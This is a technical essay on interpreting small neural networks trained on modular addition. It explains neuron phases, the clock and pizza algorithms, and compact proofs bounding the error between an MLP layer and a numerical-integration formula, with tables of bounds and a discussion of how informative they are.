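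The doubled wave has little effect on the |x|/2 half. Moving φ by half a turn reverses the main wave but leaves the doubled wave and the outgoing wave unchanged, so the first-order effects at opposite phases cancel. The |x|/2 half on its own therefore still matches the pizza formula closely. According to Yip and colleagues, this half would be enough for the network to work.

### How many trained networks show the pattern

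In 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, each neuron has the same dominant frequency on its input and output sides, excluding neurons whose largest component is a constant. Another 27 networks fail this test because of fewer than 10 of their 512 neurons. Most of the networks have three to five key frequencies.

Yip and colleagues examined the phases only in the 100 fully matching networks. In 78 of these, the relation between input and output phase has an R² above 0.9 for every key frequency. These 78 are about half of all 151 networks, although the strict frequency test accounts for much of the shortfall. Across the networks, the second-largest wave has twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons.

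The evidence for evenly spread phases is weaker. A network passed the test if the average gap between neighbouring phases exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 of the 100 networks passed. For points placed at random on a circle, the standard deviation of the gaps almost equals the average gap, so passing means only that the phases are somewhat more evenly spread than random points. The frequency-12 group of the mainline network passes narrowly, with an average of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049.

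However, the sum can approximate the integral without regular gaps if crowded and sparse stretches balance around the circle, so that the terms that vary with φ cancel as they do in the integral. For neurons of equal weight, the averages of cos(mφ) and sin(mφ) over the group should be close to zero for small whole numbers m. The values 1 and 3 matter for the x/2 half, and even values for the |x|/2 half.

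He and colleagues measured these averages for a frequency group in their own network and found them close to zero for m from 1 to 4, a property they call phase symmetry. They also found that the neurons' amplitudes were nearly identical, which makes the weights roughly equal, as the infinite-width lens requires for evenly spread phases.

### The same pattern in other networks

He and colleagues studied a network with two layers of weights and no attention. It has 512 ReLU neurons, adds modulo 23, and applies the same incoming weights to both numbers, so each neuron has a single input phase. They trained it on all input pairs and found, as Yip and colleagues did, that the output phase is double the input phase.

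Its neurons use all 11 possible frequencies, while the mainline network uses 4 of 29. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes such differences to the input. Networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a list of zeros with a single 1 tend to use every frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or more layers sharply reduces the number of frequencies used.

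The same paper shows that a few frequencies are enough when the logits are sums of equally weighted clock terms with randomly chosen frequencies. The number of frequencies its theorem requires grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, the theorem implies that four random frequencies give the correct answer a score of 4 and, with a probability of at least one half, a lead of more than 0.4 over every other answer. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Yip and colleagues usually found.

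A network with separate weights for a and b has two input phases per neuron. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks of this kind with 256 neurons to add modulo 97. In neurons with a clear dominant frequency, the output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, with a correlation of 0.9986. The doubled phase is the special case where the two input phases are equal.

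### Cosines or square waves

Swaroop also reports that the incoming weights of these networks are close to square waves, which the formula above doesn't allow for. The weights switch between a high and a low value, with intermediate values only near the switches. The main frequency accounts for about 81% of the variance in a square wave, but more than 96% for most neurons in the mainline network. This rules out square waves there, and He and colleagues likewise found an almost perfect match with cosines.

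Swaroop suggests that ReLU favours square waves because they make the network slightly more accurate. In 256-neuron networks built from formulas, square input waves gave an accuracy of 98.5% and cosines 97.9%. But the networks of Yip and colleagues and of He and colleagues also use ReLU, so ReLU cannot be the whole explanation. The three studies differ in architecture, modulus and training settings, and none isolates the cause.

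The shape of the wave makes little difference to accuracy. When Swaroop replaced the weights of networks trained on correct labels with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy was 99.96% with cosines and 99.92% with square input waves. The phases seem to matter more. Networks trained with 30% of their labels wrong scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, but replacing their weights with ideal waves that kept the existing phases raised the score to 95.8%.

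However, the shape greatly affects a bound on the layer's error. Besides its main wave, a square wave contains a wave with three times the frequency and a third of the amplitude, as well as weaker waves at higher multiples of the main frequency. A formula based on cosines would leave all of these extra waves as error.

### Random phases

The proof for randomly shifted cosine weights in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* assumes separate weights for a and b, with two independent random phases per neuron and an output phase equal to their sum. The average contribution of a neuron to the logit of c is then

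(4/(3π²)) cos(k(a+b−c)),

or about 0.135 for the correct answer. Swaroop obtained the same number for cosine weights. The expression has no factor that depends on a − b, because averaging over the two independent phases removes it. So a wide network with separate phases produces the clock's logits without needing doubled frequencies.

The proof's bound on the probability of a wrong answer for any fixed pair of inputs is very loose. For modulus 97, it falls below 1 only when the network has about 4.7 billion neurons, whereas networks that Swaroop built from cosines with random phases reached 99.99% accuracy with 512. Much of the difference arises because the proof allows any choice of frequencies, even a single frequency shared by all the neurons, which would make neighbouring answers score almost the same. Swaroop's networks used the full range of frequencies.

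### One geometry for clock and pizza

Input phases are also central to the dispute over whether clock and pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider neurons whose input is cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ′). They prove that if φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to a frequency group depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of a point in the disc of midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, which describe a torus (the surface of a ring). Neurons of this form cannot produce the clock's intermediate step, in which every pair (a, b) lands on a single circle.

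To find out which case occurs, they trained hundreds of networks and recorded the pair (a, b) to which each neuron responds most strongly. If the phases are equal, that pair has a = b. Most neurons responded most strongly at or near a = b, with both constant and ordinary attention. By a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, networks with these two kinds of attention were at least five times closer to each other than either was to a network that receives a and b separately. If this holds generally, the integral above should also describe much of what happens in networks with ordinary attention.

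The shared geometry is well supported for most neuron inputs, but some of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own results count against a complete equivalence between the two kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues proposed gradient symmetricity, a measure that compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. On this measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a distance of 0.775 between the two kinds of attention, which they label a very strong difference, though they add that the measure doesn't separate every network. They also found that with ordinary attention a few neurons receive a wave in a + b directly, so attention does a little of the multiplication that the clock requires.

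### Why training leads to these weights

Two of the 2026 papers try to explain why training produces single frequencies and matching phases. He et al. describe a competition between frequencies within each neuron. The random starting weights contain all frequencies, and the one with both a large initial amplitude and well-aligned phases grows much faster than the others until it dominates.

That analysis assumes that Fourier waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead derives the waves from the training data. When the weights are small, the main terms in the equations for their growth depend on how often each input occurs with each answer. For modular addition, these equations separate into one independent set for each Fourier frequency. Within each set, the output phase moves towards the sum of the input phases.

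In a test with modulus 7 and 50 neurons, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. The test used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the derivation requires an activation function that is smooth at zero. ReLU networks behaved similarly in experiments, but the derivation doesn't cover them.

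## Bounding the distance between the layer and its formula

The pizza formula would be exact for a layer with infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases. The frequency-12 group of the mainline network has only about 116 neurons, at irregular phases, so its sum differs from the integral. Yip and colleagues bound the difference for all inputs at once with a short calculation on the neurons' phases and weights.

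The bound covers the |x|/2 half of ReLU. The x/2 half integrates to zero, so its relative error is undefined. That half is also linear, so a table can store each input number's contribution to each logit through it.

Leaving out the constant factor ½, a neuron with phase φ contributes

h(φ) = |cos(s + φ)| · cos(t + 2φ),

where s is k(a+b)/2 and t is kc, as before. The integral of h over the full circle is (4/3) cos(t − 2s). Its size, averaged over the possible inputs, is about 4/3 × 2/π = 0.85. An error bound has to come out below 0.85 to be smaller than the quantity it concerns.

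### From weights to rectangles

The error bound starts from the picture of the layer as a row of rectangles, which Yip, Agrawal and Gross, in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster on the same work, plot for the problem 0 + 0 and the answer 0. For each key frequency, the procedure is:

1. Sort the neurons of the group by input phase φᵢ.
2. Rescale their weights wᵢ so that they add up to 2π, the length of the circle. Call the rescaled weights Δᵢ.
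3. Lay rectangles of width Δᵢ end to end around the circle in the same order. The rectangle of neuron i runs from Lᵢ to Rᵢ and has height h(φᵢ).
4. For each rectangle, integrate the distance |x − φᵢ| from x = Lᵢ to x = Rᵢ and multiply by 2, the Lipschitz constant of h.
5. Add up the results for all neurons in the group.
6. Add Δᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ| for each neuron, to allow for output phases ψᵢ that are not exactly double the input phases.

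Steps 1 to 5 give a valid bound because the rectangles cover the circle exactly once. The difference between the integral and the layer's sum therefore splits into one piece per neuron:

∫ h(x) dx − Σᵢ Δᵢ h(φᵢ) = Σᵢ ∫ [h(x) − h(φᵢ)] dx,

where the integral for neuron i runs from Lᵢ to Rᵢ. If the slope of h never exceeds 2, then h(x) and h(φᵢ) differ by at most 2|x − φᵢ|, and step 4 integrates exactly this limit.

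The argument works for any order of the neurons. A bad order puts rectangles far from their neurons' phases, which makes the bound larger but still true. Sorting the neurons would take slightly more than linear time, so the proof can list the order instead, and the program only has to confirm in linear time that every neuron appears once. Yip and colleagues would expect a full description of the layer to include such an ordering among its parameters.

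Step 6 uses the fact that a cosine never changes by more than its angle does, so replacing cos(kc + ψᵢ) with cos(kc + 2φᵢ) changes the neuron's outgoing wave by at most |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|. The other factor, |cos(s + φᵢ)|, is at most 1, so the neuron's term changes by at most Δᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|.

### Why the constant is 2

Yip and colleagues state the constant without writing out a proof, but the proof is short. Write θ for s + φ and η for t + 2φ. Where cos θ is positive, the product rule gives

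h′(φ) = −sin θ cos η − 2 cos θ sin η.

Where cos θ is negative, both signs reverse and the size stays the same. Replacing every sine and cosine by 1 would give a limit of 3. That is too pessimistic, because the sine and cosine of the same angle cannot both be 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the lengths of the two lists multiplied together, takes this into account:

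|h′(φ)| ≤ √(sin²θ + 4cos²θ) · √(cos²η + sin²η) = √(1 + 3cos²θ) ≤ 2.

The curve has a corner wherever cos θ is zero, so it has no slope there. But it is continuous at the corner, and the slopes on both sides stay within the limit, so any two values of h still differ by at most twice the distance between their phases. No constant smaller than 2 works for every s and t, because the slope reaches 2 when cos θ and sin η are both 1.

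### Why one calculation covers every input

The numbers a, b and c enter h only through s and t. They move the curve and change its shape, but they never make it steeper than 2. Once 2 replaces the slope, the calculation depends only on the phases and the ends of the rectangles, both of which come from the weights. The same result therefore holds for all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer.

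The inputs reappear only in the comparison with the average integral, which takes one evaluation for each of the 59 possible sums. This gives the target of 512 neurons plus 59 points.

Expressing the bound in logits requires multiplying it by the factors left out of h, which are ½, the pizza factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)|, and the total of the group's original weights divided by 2π. The same factors multiply the integral, so the ratio of error to integral doesn't change. Where the pizza factor is small, the possible error is small too. The sum of the rescaled bounds for the four key frequencies bounds the total quadrature error in any logit.

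### The error of one rectangle

Step 4 has a simple closed form. If the phase φ lies inside the rectangle, the distance |x − φ| rises from zero at φ to φ − L at the left end and R − φ at the right end. A graph of the distance consists of two triangles, with areas ½(φ − L)² and ½(R − φ)². Multiplying by 2 gives

(R − φ)² + (φ − L)².

If φ lies outside, the distance rises steadily from one end of the rectangle to the other. The area is then a large triangle minus a smaller one, and the result is

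|(R − φ)² − (L − φ)²|.

For a rectangle from 0 to 0.05, a phase at 0.02 gives 0.0009 + 0.0004 = 0.0013, and a phase at 0.08 gives 0.0064 − 0.0009 = 0.0055. The two expressions agree when the phase is at the edge of the rectangle.

Yip and colleagues swap the two cases in all three places where the formula appears, so a phase inside the rectangle gets the difference of squares. A program with the same mistake would return 0.0005 for the phase at 0.02, which is too low, and 0.0073 for the phase at 0.08, which is higher than necessary. It would return zero for a phase exactly at the centre, so a layer of evenly spaced neurons would get an error bound of zero. That bound is wrong because the layer's sum only approximates the integral. The order of the cases in the released code has not been verified.

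### Evenly spaced neurons

The best case for this method is a group of N neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases. Each rectangle is then 2π/N wide and has its neuron's phase at the centre. The correct formula gives (π/N)² + (π/N)² for each rectangle, and the N rectangles together give

N · 2(π/N)² = 2π²/N.

With 23 neurons the bound is 0.86, just above the average integral. With 24 it is 0.82, so 24 evenly spaced neurons are the fewest that bring it below 0.85. With 116 neurons, the number in the frequency-12 group, it is 0.17.

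For the trained frequency-12 group, the same calculation gives 0.59. The bound is more than three times the ideal value because each rectangle's width depends on its neuron's weight, while the neuron's phase can be anywhere. Suppose 116 neurons have equal weights, which makes each rectangle 0.054 radians wide, and ten phases fall within a stretch with room for only five rectangles. The ten rectangles take up twice that room, so the last one ends 0.27 radians too far along. The rectangles after it stay displaced until a stretch with fewer phases makes up the difference.

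The figure of 0.59 limits how large these displacements can be. A rectangle of width Δ whose centre is a distance m from its neuron's phase contributes at least 2Δm to the bound. Since the widths add up to 2π, the average displacement is at most 0.59/4π, or 0.047 radians. That is a little less than the width of one rectangle. (With the two cases exchanged, an average displacement of roughly 0.043 would also produce 0.59, so the number doesn't reveal which version of the formula the code uses.)

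Randomly placed phases would give a much looser bound, because the displacements would build up like a random walk that has to return to its starting point. For 116 neurons of equal weight, the bound would typically be about 1.6, nearly twice the average integral. Getting the bound below 0.85 would take more than 400 such neurons.

The gaps between neighbouring phases in the trained group are almost as irregular as random gaps. But over longer stretches, the rectangles stay much closer to their phases than they would in a random arrangement. Either crowded and sparse stretches alternate quickly, or neurons in sparse stretches have larger weights.

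### Shifting and folding

Two adjustments lower the bound with little extra work. The first is to choose where on the circle the row of rectangles begins. Because h repeats after a full turn, its integral is the same from any starting point, but a bad start displaces every rectangle by the same amount. With 116 evenly spaced neurons, starting half a rectangle too early or too late puts every phase at the edge of its rectangle and doubles the bound from 0.17 to 0.34. Yip and colleagues use the starting point that gives the lowest bound. Every starting point gives a valid bound, so a proof has to state the chosen point but doesn't have to show that it is the best. The figure of 0.59 already includes this adjustment.

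The other adjustment folds the circle in half. Moving φ by half a turn leaves |cos(s + φ)| unchanged and changes 2φ by a full turn, so h has the same value at opposite points. The integral over the full circle is therefore twice the integral over half of it. One can add half a turn to every phase in the lower half, so that all the neurons lie in the upper half, and halve the widths of the rectangles to fit the same number into half the space. After sorting the rectangles again, one calculates the bound as before and doubles it.

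How much folding helps depends on how the phases interleave. With 117 evenly spaced neurons, each folded phase lands midway between two others, and the bound halves from 0.17 to 0.08. With 116, each folded phase lands on the phase of the opposite neuron, so folding doesn't lower the bound. In an irregular group, folding helps where a crowded stretch lies opposite a sparse one, because the displacements on the two sides partly offset each other. In the trained frequency-12 group, folding lowers the integral bound from 0.59 to 0.46.

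### Bounds for the trained network

Yip and colleagues report these results for the four key frequencies of the mainline network:

| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle error (step 6) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integral bound, full circle | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Integral bound, folded | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Total, folded | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
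| Relative bound (total ÷ average integral) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The folded total is the angle error plus the folded integral bound, apart from rounding. For frequency 12, this total happens to equal the integral bound for the full circle, but the two figures measure different things.

The angle errors measure how closely the output phases follow the doubling rule. Dividing them by 2π gives the average deviation, weighted by the size of each neuron's contribution, which is 0.022 radians (1.3 degrees) for frequency 12 and about 0.6 degrees for the others. Even so, the angle error makes up nearly a quarter of the total for frequency 12, partly because step 6 assumes that all the deviations push the logit in the same direction.

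The true errors come from a brute-force check over the 59 possible sums. The 59 possible answers need no separate runs, because

cos(t + 2φ) = cos t cos 2φ − sin t sin 2φ,

so two integrals, one with cos 2φ and one with sin 2φ, determine the scores of all the answers. The true errors in the table match the cosine integral. For the sine integral, the absolute errors are 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, or between 2% and 6% of the average. Each logit combines the two, so for frequency 12 the worst error in any logit could be as high as 8%. That is still far below the proven 70%.

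Splitting ReLU into two halves before bounding it gives a much tighter bound. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues apply the method to the whole of ReLU and get totals of 0.55, 0.37, 0.40 and 0.34. The average integral there is only 0.42, because h now includes the factor ½ that the main calculation leaves out. In the same units, the split calculation gives about 0.30 for frequency 12, compared with 0.55 without the split. Splitting loses little because the x/2 half has its own exact description, although a complete bound on the layer would still have to include that half.

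### Why the bound exceeds the true error

The relative bounds are between 11 and 16 times the true errors. Some of the excess comes from using the maximum slope, 2, everywhere. When c is the correct answer, the average steepness of the curve around the circle is 0.98, about half of that. But the steep parts of the curve lie at different phases for different inputs, so using the actual slopes would mean considering the inputs again.

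The larger loss comes from ignoring signs. Where the curve slopes upwards through the middle of a rectangle, it is below the rectangle's top on the left and above it on the right. The two errors nearly cancel in the real sum, but step 4 counts both as positive. In the earlier example with five evenly spaced neurons, for the problem 0 + 0 and the answer 0, the sum for |x| is 1.26 and the exact integral is 1.33, an error of 0.08. The formula 2π²/N gives a bound of 3.95.

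Displaced rectangles have the same problem on a larger scale. A rectangle that lies too far to the right causes an error of one sign where the curve rises and the opposite sign where it falls. Over a full circle the curve rises as much as it falls, so the errors from a displacement shared by many rectangles mostly cancel in the sum, but the bound still adds an error for each rectangle.

Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the numerical integration. They would like to centre each rectangle on its neuron's phase. The rectangles would then overlap where phases are crowded and leave spaces where they are sparse. The error would depend on how far the density of rectangles is above or below 1 at each point of the curve, and neighbouring excesses and shortages would partly cancel. They do not know how to calculate these effects efficiently, and the bounds they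 can prove from uneven density are too crude.

A worst-case bound that ignores cancellation can be crude. If the phases were random, a point on the circle would lie under one rectangle on average, but often under none or two. The number of rectangles over a point would differ from 1 by about 0.74 on average. Since h can be as large as 1, the bound would be roughly 0.74 × 2π, or about 4.6.

Proofs about neural networks often run into this difficulty. Gross told Filan that the biggest open problems involve randomness, and that the simplest concerns small numbers that roughly average out to zero. It is hard to prove without a lot of computation that such numbers have no effect in the worst case. He is advising projects that try to fine-tune networks until this noise is small enough for a proof. Where the numbers cannot be removed, he suggests rearranging the network so that what works on average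 works systematically. In the modular-addition layer, that could mean spacing the phases evenly, which would lower the integral bound for frequency 12 from 0.59 to 0.17 before folding.

Fourier analysis offers another way to take the cancellation into account, which Yip and colleagues do not use. As a function of φ, h is a constant plus waves of frequency 2, 4, 6 and so on. The constant accounts for the whole integral, so all the quadrature error comes from the waves. Whatever the inputs, the amplitude of the wave with frequency 2m is at most

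Aₘ = (2/π) · [1/|4(m−1)² − 1| + 1/(4(m+1)² − 1)].

Write Sₘ for the length of the vector whose coordinates are Σᵢ Δᵢ cos(2mφᵢ) and Σᵢ Δᵢ sin(2mφᵢ). The quadrature error is then at most

A₁S₁ + A₂S₂ + A₃S₃ + …

Computing each Sₘ takes one pass over the neurons, and Sₘ is small when crowded and sparse stretches balance. No Sₘ can exceed 2π, and the amplitudes fall quickly, so all the terms after the fortieth add up to at most 0.05. Forty passes over the group would therefore give a sound bound for every input, and the number of steps would still be proportional to the number of neurons.

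For 116 evenly spaced neurons, the first 57 terms are zero and the whole series comes to about 0.001, compared with 0.17 from the slope method. The result for the trained network would depend on its actual phases. The near-zero averages that He and colleagues measured in their own network suggest that the first and largest terms may be small in trained networks too.

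## Judging whether the bound says anything

For frequency 12, the short calculation guarantees that the layer's sum stays within 0.59 of the formula. Whether that is informative depends on what 0.59 is compared with: what anybody could have guessed, an easily computed bound that ignores the interpretation, the layer's actual error, or the error that a user of the guarantee could tolerate.

### Guessing zero

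Every network has an accuracy of at least 0%, which gives a baseline for judging a lower bound on accuracy. An upper bound on a layer's error has no such baseline, because weights can be arbitrarily large and so no finite limit holds for every layer.

Yip and colleagues instead compare the bound with the error from guessing that the layer's output is always zero, a guess that requires no knowledge of the layer. That error equals the size of the output. For the |x| sum, the formula gives a size of (4/3)|cos(k(a+b−c))|, which averages 0.85. They count a bound as non-vacuous if it is below this average, and the bounds for all four key frequencies are.

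The relative bound compares a worst-case error with an average, so a value of 0.70 for frequency 12 does not mean that every output is within 70% of the value the formula gives. The error bound of 0.59 is fairly small compared with the integral of 1.33 for the correct answer, but the integral falls to 0.04 for answers about a quarter of a turn away. For 18 of the 59 possible values of a + b − c, the bound is larger than the integral's absolute value, so the guarantee doesn't determine whether the output is positive or negative. The same is true for 12 of the 59 values at frequency 22.

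The bound is a worst case, so the like-for-like baseline is the worst error of the zero guess, which is 1.33. The four bounds are between 30% and 44% of that. The zero guess's average error is a stricter baseline, so comparing a worst-case bound with it doesn't make the result look better than it is. Requiring the bound to beat the zero guess on every input would be unreasonable, because the bound would have to be 0.04 or less, which is about the size of the true error.

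### Without the split

Whether the bound is informative also depends on splitting ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2 and bounding only the |x|/2 term. Without the split, the average integral halves but the bounds hardly fall. Yip and colleagues still have to use the slope limit of 2. Because ReLU is zero on half of the circle, they can count just the larger half of the rectangles, but this lowers the bounds only a little.

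| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, absolute-value part | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Average integral | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bound, whole of ReLU | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Average integral | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Frequency 12 now fails because 0.55 is larger than 0.42, and frequency 21 only just passes. The weights and the interpretation are the same in both calculations, so the failure comes from the method of proof.

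The two results don't cover the same thing, though. The figure of 0.55 limits the error of both halves together, while 0.59 (about 0.30 in the units of the whole ReLU) leaves the x/2 half out. A fair comparison has to add that half back. It is the simpler of the two, because

cos(s + φ) cos(t + 2φ) = ½ cos(t − s + φ) + ½ cos(t + s + 3φ),

so two passes over the neurons, one for the waves in φ and one for those in 3φ, are enough to bound its sum for all inputs. By the brute-force figures of Yip and colleagues, its error for frequency 12 is about 0.03 in the same units. If the two passes gave a similar number, the total would be about 0.33, and frequency 12 would pass after all.

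### Cheap bounds that ignore the interpretation

Beating the zero guess is meaningful because interval arithmetic fails to do so. Applied to the same sum, interval arithmetic treats |cos(s + φᵢ)| as any number between 0 and 1 and the outgoing wave as any number between −1 and 1. The rescaled weights add up to 2π, so this method only shows that the output lies between −6.28 and 6.28. Each limit is more than seven times the average integral in size.

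Interval arithmetic can give a tighter range if it is applied to each answer separately. The outgoing weights are then known, and only the neurons' activity is uncertain. The highest possible output is the sum of the positive outgoing weights. For evenly spread phases, this gives a range of about −2 to 2. The linear bounds in general-purpose verifiers can't improve on this range without splitting the problem into cases. They have to cover an input at the centre of the circle, where they allow each neuron's absolute value to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

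A range of −2 to 2 is still useless. It is wider than the formula's own range of −1.33 to 1.33, and it cannot show that the correct answer's score is positive. The quadrature bound is tight enough to show this. For frequency 12, it puts that score between 0.74 and 1.92 before multiplication by the pizza factor.

| Baseline | Size | Bound for frequency 12 | Bound for frequency 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
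| Intervals, all answers at once | 6.28 | 9% | 6% |
| Intervals, one answer at a time | about 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Largest integral | 1.33 | 44% | 30% |
| Average integral | 0.85 | 70% | 48% |
| Average integral, whole of ReLU | 0.42 | 130% | 80% |

The last row uses the whole-ReLU bounds. The guarantee for frequency 12 is excellent or worthless depending on the row, so a reader can't judge a percentage without knowing what it is a percentage of.

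### The true error

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the layer's true errors. For an accuracy bound, Gross and colleagues measure tightness as the bound divided by the true accuracy, a ratio that can't exceed 1. The ratio of an error bound to the true error has no such limit, and when the true error is small, the ratio can be large even if the difference between the two is small.

A layer of 116 evenly spaced neurons fits the interpretation perfectly, yet its bound of 0.17 is at least 170 times the true error. This ratio is far worse than the trained layer's, so using it to measure understanding would wrongly suggest that the perfect layer is the one nobody understands.

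The comparison also requires a brute-force check, so its main use is to test a method on small networks before applying it to larger ones.

### Other trained networks

Everything so far concerns one network. Yip and colleagues repeated the calculation for the 100 networks, out of 151, whose neurons have matching input and output frequencies. These networks have 358 key frequencies in total. For 295 of the frequencies (82%), the brute-force errors for the cosine and sine integrals of both halves of ReLU were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median bound was 0.40, or 47% of the average integral, and 99% of the bounds were below 0.85.

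They conclude that the method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever a network performs this kind of integration. The evidence supports this conclusion for networks that meet that condition. They chose the 295 cases by their true errors, which would not be available to a program working in linear time, and they don't summarise the bounds for the other 63. Judging by its label, "normalised abs integral bound", the quantity may also leave out the angle error, which adds between 0.06 and 0.14 in the mainline network.

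Counting frequencies also makes the result look better than counting networks would. A guarantee about a network's answers needs a bound for each of its key frequencies. If the 63 excluded cases came from 63 different networks, only 37 of the 100 networks would have all their bounds, but many more would if the cases were concentrated in a few networks.

### Whether the correct answer wins

The most demanding test of a bound is whether it is tight enough for the guarantee's purpose. Someone using a network to add numbers wants the correct sum to get the highest score. An error of 0.59 doesn't matter if the correct sum leads by 3, but if it leads by only 0.1, the error could give a wrong sum the highest score.

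An idealised case gives a sense of the scale. The two inputs are equal, so the pizza factor is 1 at every frequency, and the four key frequencies have equal weight. In the units of the |x| sum, the correct answer then scores 4 × 4/3 = 5.33. The next-highest score is 2.52, for an answer 19 away from the correct one, so the gap is 2.8.

The obvious test is to bound the two logits separately. The four bounds add up to 1.86, so in the worst case the correct answer's logit is 1.86 too low and the rival's is 1.86 too high. The total of 3.7 exceeds the gap between the two logits, so the test fails for this rival. It fails for another 13 of the 58 wrong answers.

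But the same neurons produce both logits, and their errors can't both be at their worst in opposite directions. The difference between the outgoing waves for two answers is itself a wave of the same frequency in φ:

cos(kc + 2φ) − cos(kc′ + 2φ) = −2 sin(k(c − c′)/2) sin(k(c + c′)/2 + 2φ).

The error calculation therefore applies to the difference, with the bound for a single logit multiplied by the height of the new wave. For answers 19 apart and frequency number f (12, 18, 21 or 22), that height is 2|sin(19πf/59)|.

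| Key frequency | Gap | Error, logits bounded separately | Height of the difference wave | Error, difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Total | 2.8 | 3.7 | | 1.8 |

The possible error is now 1.8, below the gap of 2.8, so the correct answer scores higher. The possible error shrinks most at frequency 22, where the two answers are close together on the circle. Because they are close, this frequency adds little to the gap and can add only a little to the error.

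The argument also covers all the other wrong answers. Let S be the square root of the sum of the four squared heights. The gap equals (2/3)S², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error is at most 0.94 S, so the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one whenever S exceeds 1.41. The smallest value of S is 2.05, which occurs for the wrong answer 19 away from the correct one.

The guarantee doesn't extend to all pairs of inputs. When a and b differ, the pizza factors shrink both the gap and the error, but by different amounts at different frequencies. For 0 + 4, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 22, which best separates the correct answer, 4, from 24. The gap between them falls to 0.46, less than the possible error of 0.51, so the test fails narrowly. The trained network still gets this sum right, with help from the doubled waves that the idealised logits leave out.

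The calculation shows that errors of the proven size are compatible with correct answers in the easiest case, provided that one bounds the right quantity. It is not a theorem about the trained network, because the real frequency groups have unequal strengths and the calculation leaves out the x/2 half of ReLU, the skip connection and the weaker waves in the weights.

Wu and colleagues apply this kind of test to complete networks. Their verifier builds an idealised model from the interpretation and calculates the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. It then bounds the distance between the idealised model's logits and the real model's. An input pair counts towards the proven accuracy only if the margin is larger than this bound. The result is an accuracy, so the baseline problem does not arise.

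### Bounds as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues present their bound as evidence that the layer performs numerical integration. This draws on a more general proposal that we can measure how well somebody understands a network by how tight a bound they can get from a short calculation.

Researchers usually test an interpretation by ablation. They replace the parts of the network it doesn't describe, for example with zeros or averages, and see whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which in effect gives those parts the values that do the most damage. If the network still works, the interpretation has left nothing important out. They propose judging how faithful an interpretation is to the network by how tight the bound is, and found some support for this in networks that pick the largest number.

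Tightness alone is not enough to judge a bound, because the brute-force check gives a perfectly tight bound without using any understanding of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore also consider the amount of computation required, which they treat as a measure of simplicity. They compared four approaches to interpretability against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. This assessment is not independent, since Jaburi also worked on the proofs of Wu and colleagues.

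In the modular-addition layer, the bound detects false interpretations. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, they would differ from the doubled input phases by a quarter of a turn on average. The angle error alone would then be about 9.9, more than ten times the average integral. Frequency 12 passes only if the average deviation is below about 3.6 degrees, which no layer could achieve by chance.

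The best evidence for the proposal comes from a disagreement between two earlier groups of researchers, who studied the same kind of network, trained to combine rearrangements of objects, but described two different algorithms. In one account, each neuron's weights are nearly constant on certain sets of rearrangements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues turned this account into a verifier, which proved a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks they trained. The idealised models gave the correct answer the highest score, but the bound on how far the real networks could differ from them was much larger than that answer's lead.

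A verifier based on Wu and colleagues' own, more detailed account gave an average bound of 50.4%, with about half of the networks near 100% and the other half at 0%. They found that many of the networks at 0% deviated from the account. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied. Others lacked some of the required neurons, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum in the way that Yip and colleagues describe.

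The bound was much higher for networks without a known deviation from the interpretation. Those 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for all of the 50.4% average across the 100 networks, so the bounds for the other 45 were close to zero. But only 45 of the 100 networks had a bound of 95% or more, so about ten of the 55 fell short even though they seem to fit the interpretation.

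Wu and colleagues also conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against one. By contrast, they suggest, experiments that intervene on a network's internal values may be good at refuting an explanation but are weaker at confirming one. The proponents of the coset account had run such experiments, and the results seemed to support it. Wu and colleagues ran them on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results seemed to support it there too.

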